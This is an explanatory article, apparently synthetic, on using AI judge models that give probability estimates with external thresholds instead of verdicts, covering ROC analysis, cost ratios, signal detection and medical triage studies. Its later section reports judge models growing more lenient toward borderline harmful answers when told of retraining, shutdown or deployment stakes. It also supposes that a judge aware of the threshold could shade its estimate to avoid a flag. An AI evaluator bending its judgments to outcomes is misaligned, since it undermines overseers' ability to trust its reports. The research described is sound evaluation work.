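# Asking AI evaluators for estimates instead of verdicts

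## Verdicts, estimates and thresholds

A judge model is a language model that people use to evaluate text, usually text that another model wrote. Suppose it evaluates a chatbot's answer to a question about mixing household cleaning products. It can return a verdict, such as "unsafe", or an estimate, such as a 30% probability that the answer is unsafe. A rule outside the model then turns the estimate into a decision, for example by flagging every answer at 20% or above. Both designs flag this answer, but the second makes the 20% threshold visible, so people can question it, change it, or work out how it affects the other answers in the queue.

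Some products return both verdicts and estimates. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model for detecting harmful content. For each item, the model returns an overall yes/no flag, along with a yes/no flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm. According to OpenAI's guide *Moderation*, developers use the results to filter content, send requests for review or act against accounts. Developers who use the scores have to choose a cut-off themselves instead of accepting whatever trade-off OpenAI built into the flags.

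Researchers call using a large language model as an evaluator "LLM-as-a-judge". *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) lists its main uses as model evaluation, data filtering and reward modelling, which means scoring a model's outputs to train it. The same paper tests a newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, which writes no text and returns a probability for each allowed answer in one pass. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that programmers use judge models to grade code when running tests or finding enough human reviewers is impractical. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used judge models. The judge graded or benchmarked outputs in 37 of them, supplied a training signal in three, and was one part of a larger system of models in nine. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested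 the judge for any kind of bias.

Criminal courts used the same design earlier, with simpler statistics. Tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, both common in the United States, estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a predictive model's raw output is a probability, which someone must convert into a category such as "high risk". They regard the choice of cutoff, such as 20% or 45%, as a normative matter, not an empirical one.

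### Two kinds of error

A rule that turns estimates into decisions can flag a safe answer (a false positive, or false alarm) or pass an unsafe one (a false negative, or missed case). An invented example shows how these errors trade off. Suppose a judge model has rated 1,000 answers, 100 of which are actually unsafe. For simplicity, assume it uses only four values.

| Estimated probability of "unsafe" | Answers | In fact unsafe | In fact safe |
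|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 105 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The estimates here are calibrated, meaning that they match how often answers are actually unsafe. For example, of the 150 answers given a 30% chance of being unsafe, 45 are unsafe. Estimates from real judges are often not calibrated.

With a threshold of 50%, the judge flags only the top row, catching 30 of the 100 unsafe answers and raising 20 false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 30%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 880 of 900, or 98%. With a threshold of 20%, the judge flags the top two rows, which raises sensitivity to 75% but lowers specificity to 86%, with 125 false alarms. The answer about cleaning products is in the second row, so lowering the threshold from 50% to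 20% changes its verdict from pass to fail, even though its estimate stays the same.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which threshold is better. The 50% threshold gets 910 decisions right and the 20% threshold gets 850, while a rule that never flags anything gets 900. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the same warning for courts, noting that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

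Statisticians show all the thresholds at once with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is also used in signal detection theory. It plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that each point represents a different threshold applied to the same group. The table gives three points between the corners of the plot: 30% sensitivity at a 2% false alarm rate, 75% at 14%, and 90% at 46%.

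The area under this curve, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-case. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. With ties counted as half, the unsafe answer has the higher estimate in 75,875 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For six pretrial risk tools, a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found values from 0.42, which is worse than random, to 0.82.

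AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is useful for comparing judges but cannot help choose a threshold. Halving every estimate in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.84, because the order of the estimates does not change. But a rule that flags answers at 20% would then catch 30 unsafe answers instead of 75.

### From costs to a threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Write p for the probability that the item is a true case, c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set out the derivation for a choice between acting and holding back. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is the better choice,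 or at least no worse, when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Collecting the terms in p on one side gives the threshold:

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a missed case is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%. At ten times as bad it falls to 1/11, about 9%, and if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed case, it rises to 10/11, about 91%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so somebody has to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed unsafe answer, but they don't have to say how bad either error is on its own.

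The table confirms this. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 5, the threshold of 1/6, which flags the top two rows, gives a total loss of 125 + 5 × 25 = 250. A threshold of 1/2 gives 20 + 5 × 70 = 370. If both errors count as 1, the lower threshold does worse, with a total loss of 150 against 90.

Following the threshold rule often means acting on the less likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard source for the rule, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability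 of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. The bank can use the same fraud model for both payments and change only the threshold.

In the formula, "cost" means the extra cost of an error over the right decision in the same situation, and it is easy to lose track of that baseline. Elkan's example is a well-known German credit dataset, whose published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so it cannot cost 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Correcting this doesn't change the threshold. If a repaid loan counts as +1, a default as −5 and a refusal as 0, the bank still breaks even at a default probability of 1/6. But the published costs do distort comparisons of total losses across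 different groups of customers. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* still uses the dataset to show that the software's default threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best one for the task.

The formula also assumes that p is a calibrated probability. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), one of the main benefits of calibrated probabilities is that a user can set the threshold directly from the costs. If the scores are uncalibrated, the costs don't justify a threshold of 1/6.

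The judge model can sometimes apply the rule itself, but the evidence on small models is discouraging. Yamin and colleagues gave six open models of up to 12 billion parameters a case and the costs of both errors, and asked for a probability and an action together. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability in the same response. Reasoning reduced the rate to 5–8% for the three most coherent models, and the paper describes frontier models as already fairly coherent. Even so, applying the rule only requires comparing two numbers, which a line of code can do without error.

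### Bias and noise

"Bias" can mean an average error or a psychological mechanism that produces errors, a distinction the psychologist Daniel Kahneman draws in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. A judge model is biased in the first sense if it passes too many answers overall, a tendency known as leniency. It is biased in the second sense if it responds to a cue that should not matter. Li and colleagues name three such cues: the order of the answers, their length, and whether they come from the judge's own model family.

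A judge can respond strongly to a cue and still have an average error of zero. Suppose it favours whichever of two answers it reads first, and an evaluator shuffles the order. If the two models are equally good, each gains from this preference as often as it loses, so the errors cancel on average. The preference is as strong as before, but its effect is now scatter in the verdicts.

This kind of scatter is noise, which is unsystematic variation between judgments of the same item. In Kahneman's equation, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. If a judge's estimates are 10 points too low on average and also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean squared error is 200, and removing either the bias or the noise halves it. Noise can't be seen in a single judgment, so an evaluator has to repeat the question to detect it.

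Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, both now well behind the frontier, to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict. That rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the pairs were deliberately close in quality. Part of it may also reflect a preference for whichever answer came first rather than noise, since the order varied between repeats and one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first answer in 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan also found that a majority vote over 11 repeats matched the 50-repeat majority 95% of the time. Majority voting reduces only noise, so if the judge's usual answer is wrong, the vote will produce that wrong answer more consistently.

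Differences between judges are harder to classify as noise or bias. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge model ten times on the same outputs and compared three judges. The spread between judges was two to four times the spread across one judge's repeated runs. Kahneman would call variation among interchangeable judges "system noise". But if a team uses only one judge model, that noise becomes a fixed bias, and the team cannot tell its direction without some cases whose answers it knows.

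A meaningless cue can also push errors in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added noise, in the form of typos and informal spelling, to text that four judge models were checking for social bias. The content stayed the same, but in all 25 conditions the judges as a group switched from "neutral" to "biased" more often than the reverse. Among the most fragile judges, the ratio reached 120 to 1.

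A judge's mistakes can bias a total even when they show no visible pattern individually. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and fails 10% of correct ones. A model that is right half the time gets an expected pass rate of 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. On average, this judge overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above 75%, so the 40-point gap between the two models shrinks to 24. This is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the judge's two error rates alongside its scores.

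These problems can remain when an estimate replaces the verdict, because bias can enter at each of four steps: the evaluator elicits a number from the judge model, corrects it against cases with known answers, combines it with other numbers about the same item, and compares the result with a threshold. Typos or answer order may shift a probability as easily as a verdict. The known cases may differ from the new ones in ways that make the correction wrong. If two scores both rise with the length of an answer, a formula that adds them counts length twice. A badly chosen cost ratio pushes every borderline decision the same way, however good the estimates are. For example, if a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, an evaluator who keeps the default threshold of 1/2 will, on the numbers in the table, let through 45 more unsafe answers in every thousand.

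## How a verdict hides a choice between two kinds of error

A judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" still applies a threshold, but nobody has written it down. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the senses, separates that threshold from the judge's ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. A judge that cannot recognise unsafe answers needs retraining or replacing, while one that recognises them but rarely flags them may need only a lower threshold for flagging.

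### Ability and threshold

*Beyond detection rate* summarises the simplest version of the theory, in which each item gives an observer some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies from item to item, and the distributions for signals and non-signals overlap. The observer answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can move the criterion when the payoffs for hits and false alarms change.

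Suppose safe answers produce evidence centred on 0 and unsafe answers produce evidence centred on 2, both in bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Judge A calls an answer unsafe if the evidence exceeds 1.0. It catches 84% of unsafe answers and raises false alarms on 16% of safe ones. Judge B uses the same evidence with a threshold of 1.5, so it catches 69% and raises false alarms on 7%.

Someone who sees only the verdicts can still work out that the judges are equally able. Write H for the hit rate, which is the same as sensitivity, and F for the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1. The standard formulas are

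d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how far apart the two distributions are, and c measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the judge is biased against flagging.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Hits | 84% | 69% |
| False alarms | 16% | 7% |
| d′ | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 |
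| c | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy if half of answers are unsafe | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy if a tenth of answers are unsafe | 84% | 91% |

Both judges have an AUROC of 0.92, but A would look better on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, while B would look better on a more realistic one, with few unsafe answers.

Each threshold also implies how many times as bad a missed case is as a false alarm. Anyone who uses a judge's verdicts accepts that ratio, even though nobody gave the judge one. At A's threshold of 1.0, the two distributions are equally high, and at B's threshold of 1.5, the unsafe one is 2.7 times as high. If a tenth of answers are unsafe, an answer exactly at the threshold has a 10% chance of being unsafe for A and a 23% chance for B. By the threshold formula, A's verdicts make sense if a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's if it is 3.3 times as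 bad.

Real models differ in this way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small open models deciding whether a request needs an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

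Dong and colleagues compared thresholds across 44 open models using questions they wrote about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to calculate how much each action would help. Of the 21 models whose thresholds they could estimate well, 18 said "yes" less often than the rule warranted. When the researchers reversed the question, so that "no" meant "act", they found that four of the 16 models they tested mainly had a bias toward the word "no".

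The instructions that a developer gives a model can also move its threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compares how often 13 models refused safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of instruction. The kind of instruction explained 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in c, but only 8% for d′. Every model had a lower c when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The evidence is weaker for the three frontier models, which the researchers tested on only about 30 requests each.

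The formulas for d′ and c assume that both distributions have the same spread, which doesn't seem to hold for language models. If the spreads are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) at different thresholds gives a line with slope 1. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 in three models answering factual questions. With a slope of 0.6, a judge that raises its threshold until false alarms fall from 16% to 7% appears to gain 0.2 in d′, although its ability is unchanged. This effect could explain part of the small differences in d′ between instructions that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. AUROC doesn't depend on the equal-spread assumption, but calculating it requires estimates, not just verdicts.

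### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

The most detailed attempt to find a hidden threshold in a deployed product is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer consumers' health questions, the researchers tested how urgently it told patients to seek care. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, any false reassurance or alarm, and any obstacle to getting care, producing 960 responses.

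The prompt required the tool to answer with one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. It had to choose even if it would normally ask questions. Three physicians set the correct answers and accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half the vignettes.

Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended C instead of D. For patients who could safely stay at home, the tool recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses, though it never sent them to the emergency room. A four-letter scale has three thresholds, and these errors suggest that the tool set them inconsistently, low for seeing a doctor and high for emergency care. Where the physicians accepted either C or D, the tool chose C 73% of the time.

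The tool's explanations are consistent with both a high threshold and poor medical judgment. In the asthma cases, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it sometimes named the condition but called it "early" or "mild" and recommended C. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect it was confusing the condition with ordinary high blood sugar, which a lower threshold would not fix.

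The 52% miss rate is a poor guide to emergencies in general. All 64 responses come from variants of four vignettes describing two scenarios, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool missed none of 128 emergencies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

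### Recovering the hidden cost ratio

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked whether the failure lay in recognising emergencies or in deciding what to do about them. They reduced the four letters to one question, whether the patient needed emergency care now, and set aside the 384 responses for which either C or D was acceptable. Of the remaining 576 cases, 64 were emergencies. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms on about 10% of the other cases. The original study's supplementary tables show that in at least 50 of these roughly 51 false alarms, the physicians considered it appropriate for the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, so almost none involved people with minor complaints.

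The researchers then gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning. One was GPT-5-mini, the small model that ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions, and asked for a yes-or-no decision in a separate query. With high reasoning, the probabilities had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, which means the models ranked emergencies above other cases very well. Yamin and colleagues concluded that much of ChatGPT Health's failure could reflect an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals rather than an inability to recognise emergencies.

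To measure such preferences, the researchers compared each model's decisions with its own probability estimates. A logistic regression on the decisions gave the break-even probability t, above which the model tends to refer. Solving the threshold formula for the ratio of the two errors' weights then gives (1 − t)/t. The method does not require knowing the correct answers, so they could use all of the original study's 1,248 cases, including the ambiguous and supplementary ones. In most settings, a single threshold reproduced 80–100% of a model's decisions.

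Without instructions about costs, the models' recovered ratios favoured avoiding missed emergencies, moderately or strongly depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, so a hospital could not have predicted them. But the ratios are only as meaningful as the probabilities behind them, and Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability of needing emergency care to a group of patients, half of whom need it, and refers everyone at or above 10%. Its recovered cost ratio is 9, but a calibrated model that referred the same patients would have a ratio of 1.

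The researchers also stated cost ratios in the prompt, from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the recovered ratios matched them. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the stated ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Stating a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio gave similar results.

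### How much the threshold explains

ChatGPT Health lay below the ROC curve drawn from GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so a badly placed threshold was not its whole problem. A bad threshold alone would have left it on the curve. The textbook model with equal spreads gives a rough sense of the gap. An AUROC of 0.95, the lowest value in the main test, corresponds to a d′ of 2.3. A judge with that ability and a 10% false alarm rate should catch about 85% of emergencies, not 48%. If it caught only 48% because its threshold was too high, its false alarm rate should be about 1%.

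The steering result has a similar problem. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% "without increasing unnecessary referrals". Lowering a threshold cannot normally do this, because a lower threshold flags everyone the higher one did and more. Unnecessary referrals stay level only if every newly flagged patient is a real emergency. Something else must have improved, perhaps how consistently the decisions followed the probabilities. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT Health's decisions may not have reflected one consistent set of priorities.

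The comparison also involves two different systems. The version of ChatGPT Health in the original study is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. Of the models tested, GPT-5-mini made decisions most like the product's, which supports the report that the product ran on it. But the product had to write an explanation and pick one of four letters, while GPT-5-mini answered yes or no. Either the undisclosed instructions or the change of question could explain part of the gap.

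The question's format alone can change the result considerably. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, though not ChatGPT Health, on the four emergency vignettes. With the original prompt, the models chose something less urgent than D 17% of the time. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to reply with a single letter.

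All the free-text "misses" were Cs. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two judge models had to turn this conditional advice into one letter, so part of the 50% reflects where they drew the line between C and D. But the tested models generated a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may also have changed.

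The answers labeled correct are open to dispute too. The physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient needed the emergency room immediately. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health would have 5 misses in 32 responses, or 16%. Analyzing thresholds can't settle which answer is right, because hits and false alarms both depend on the labels.

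There is some direct evidence that a model can lose information when it turns a case into a letter. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same 60 vignettes. Classifiers using the activity over the case description identified cases where emergency care was appropriate with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The signal was weaker just before the model chose its letter. With so few cases this is suggestive at best, and a classifier may find information that the model does not use.

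The expanded set of 1,248 cases somewhat strengthens the argument about thresholds, because its 640 emergencies come from 20 scenarios instead of two. AUROCs on this set were still 0.88 to 0.94, and ChatGPT Health fell less far below the curve. When prompted to prioritise safety, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 30% more emergencies, with a marginal rise in unnecessary referrals. But in 448 of the 640 emergencies, the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed emergency care immediately, so C was an acceptable answer by the original standard. The threshold probably explains a substantial part of the missed emergencies, but the evidence is not enough to determine how much.

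### Yes-or-no answers about medical images

Researchers can locate the threshold more easily when they can read the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities from four open models that answered questions about medical images. They calculated a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A model that always gives the more likely of the two words applies a threshold of 0.5 to this score, regardless of the question or how serious each kind of error would be.

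A threshold of 0.5 was often a bad choice for MedGemma-27B, a Google model adapted to medicine. The researchers asked the model about chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, and chose new thresholds on a separate set of images by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

| Question | AUROC | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | New threshold | Sensitivity / specificity at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
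| No finding (a normal X-ray) | 0.921 | 0% / 100% | 0.005 | 94.5% / 69.6% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.902 | 70.0% / 90.0% | 0.072 | 85.0% / 79.2% |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 0.855 | 99.4% / 10.8% | 0.899 | 74.0% / 81.9% |

On the first question, the model ranked images about as well as judges A and B ranked answers, yet it never called an X-ray normal. Someone who saw only its verdicts would conclude that it could not recognise a normal X-ray. The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings, so by this standard the model said "no" too often. The prompt's instruction to answer "no" if the image was indeterminate may partly explain this.

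The new thresholds also reflect a choice between errors. On the "no finding" question, a specificity of 69.6% means the model would call about 30% of abnormal X-rays normal. The original threshold was useless for picking out healthy patients, but it never missed an abnormal image. Maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity gives a percentage point of each equal weight, and a hospital that wants to avoid missing disease would choose a different threshold.

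A new threshold also cannot help a model that can't tell positive cases from negative ones. On a set of eye photographs, MedGemma-27B had an average AUROC of 0.494, no better than chance. Wienholt and colleagues use AUROC to diagnose poor verdicts. A high AUROC suggests that the threshold is at fault, while one near 0.5 suggests that the model is.

### What is lost when a measurement is cut in two

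Even a well-chosen threshold loses information. Medical statisticians have long studied this loss, because researchers often split continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, into "high" and "low". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that such labels help clinicians treat patients, but argue that splitting measurements this way is unnecessary and harmful in statistical analysis. Splitting a measurement at its median reduces the power to detect a relationship by as much as discarding a third of the data would.

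If two normally distributed measurements are weakly correlated, splitting one at its median multiplies the correlation by √(2/π), or about 0.80. The information in a sample depends on the square of the correlation, so the split keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information and loses 36%. *Checking assumptions* gives the same 36% loss for a correlation of 0.4, and notes that the loss grows as the split moves away from the centre. By a similar calculation, a threshold that flags only the top 10% of items keeps about 34% of the information. A thousand such verdicts would then be about as useful as 340 estimates for detecting, say, whether longer answers tend to be less safe.

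A verdict loses more information about some items than others. Altman and Royston point out that splitting people into two groups at a cutoff treats those just either side of it as very different, while hiding large differences within each group. With a 20% threshold, a judge gives opposite verdicts to answers with a 19% and a 21% chance of being unsafe, but the same verdict to answers at 21% and 95%. If an update to a chatbot lowered the typical risk from 15% to 8%, the verdicts might not change at all. In one of Altman and Royston's examples, a model of the outlook for patients with a liver disease explained 31% more of the variability when it used the exact level of bilirubin, a substance in the blood, than when it used only whether the level was above or below the median.

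Choosing the threshold after looking at the results makes the problem worse. Researchers sometimes try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the most convincing result, which exaggerates the difference between the groups and often produces a spurious finding. Wienholt and colleagues avoided this by choosing their thresholds on one set of images and reporting performance on another.

Several categories are much better than two. According to Altman and Royston, the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups. The four letters in the ChatGPT Health data show that every missed emergency was a C, one step short of the right answer, and that the tool told many people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home. If the letters are reduced to "emergency" or "not an emergency", a C counts the same as an A, and all 83 unnecessary recommendations to see a doctor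 count as correct.

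## What happens when the judge knows the consequences

Suppose a hospital considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If it asks a judge model for a verdict, it has to include this in the prompt, because the right verdict depends on it. The hospital can leave it out by asking instead for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, which doesn't depend on how bad each mistake would be.

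The main argument for separating the estimate from the decision is that knowing what a verdict will cause can distort it. A person may bend the verdict to get the outcome they prefer, and a language model may simply react to the text about consequences. A judge that gives only an estimate has less reason and less opportunity to bend its answer. Separation also makes bending easier to detect, because adding a sentence about consequences shouldn't change a probability, though it may change a verdict in the way the evaluator wanted.

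Asking for a number only works if the judge doesn't know how the evaluator will use it. A judge that leans towards passing answers, and knows the evaluator flags them at 20% or above, can report 19% to avoid a flag.

### Telling the judge that a model might be retrained

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models change their verdicts when they know what will happen to the model they are judging. They call this "stakes signaling". They collected 1,520 answers to harmful or adversarial requests from HarmBench and WildGuard and ordinary questions from MT-Bench. Each answer was safe, borderline, overtly harmful or a refusal. On household chemicals, for example, the safe answer warns people never to store bleach and ammonia together. The borderline answer describes the reaction between them, adds that it goes faster at higher concentrations, and leaves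 out the safety advice.

Three open models, all well behind today's frontier, labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three added two sentences, one describing the evaluation and one stating a consequence: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments. The answers were the same under every prompt, so their content can't explain any difference in labels between prompts.

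On the two sets of harmful requests, the largest shift was in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on borderline HarmBench answers. The model labeled 33.1% of these answers unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned deployment. The table shows the share of borderline answers each judge labeled unsafe.

| Judge and question set | Baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
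| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Every judge flagged fewer borderline answers on HarmBench, whichever consequence it was told about, but only DeepSeek-V3 did so consistently on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report that flagging fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two sets and all four types of answer. But the figures in their detailed tables give an average fall of 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard.

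The paper's main statistic also makes the effect look more uniform than it was. The paper divides the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, answer type, consequence and question set, and reports that the share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58. The detailed tables show 46 falls, 10 cells with no change and 16 rises, which gives 56 rather than 58. Falls still outnumber rises by almost three to one, but the significance test wrongly treats the cells as independent. Each baseline appears in three cells, so if a judge happened to flag unusually many answers in one baseline run, all three comparisons would show a fall.

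The MT-Bench results, which are not among the 72 cells, include larger shifts in both directions. When the prompt mentioned deployment, DeepSeek-V3 called 61.3% of the borderline answers unsafe, down from 73.8%. The judges called more than half of the refusals to answer ordinary questions "unsafe", and mentioning any of the consequences raised that share for every judge. The DeepSeek-R1 figures for refusals come from only about ten refusals per prompt.

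On HarmBench, the judges' thresholds seem to have changed more than their ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. When the prompt mentioned retraining, Qwen flagged fewer borderline answers, but it also flagged fewer safe ones (7.3% instead of 10.0%). If the borderline answers count as unsafe, Qwen's sensitivity (d′) stayed at 1.0 while its threshold (c) rose from 0.78 to 0.95. The d′ of the other two judges changed by less than 0.1.

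A higher threshold could be sensible if a false alarm leads to needless retraining, but not if high scores lead to the model's release to millions of users, because a missed unsafe answer would then do more harm. Gupta and colleagues expected stricter verdicts in the release condition, but on HarmBench they mostly found more lenient ones. They speculate that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict that the models learned in training. A simpler explanation is that the judges may have reacted to the two extra sentences in the prompt, regardless of their content. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition with two neutral sentences.

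DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words such as "retrain", "shut down", "consequence" and "production", and reported no matches in 4,560 judgments. They concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But a keyword search can miss paraphrases, and a count of exactly zero is a little suspicious, because words as common as "consequence" and "production" should have turned up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful answers.

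The experiment is evidence that a judge shouldn't know the consequences, but it doesn't show that a judge who does know them would give a more reliable estimate than verdict. The judges also scored each answer from 1 to 5, but Gupta and colleagues analysed only the verdicts and couldn't see the probabilities behind the judges' words. The scores may have moved as much as the verdicts did.

### Probabilities that change when costs appear

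Yamin and colleagues measured what happens to the probability estimates in the experiment on six small models, whose actions often contradicted those estimates. They took 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education, and turned ten rows from each into short descriptions. One described a 27-year-old student who had passed none of nine courses, and the models had to estimate how likely the student was to drop out.

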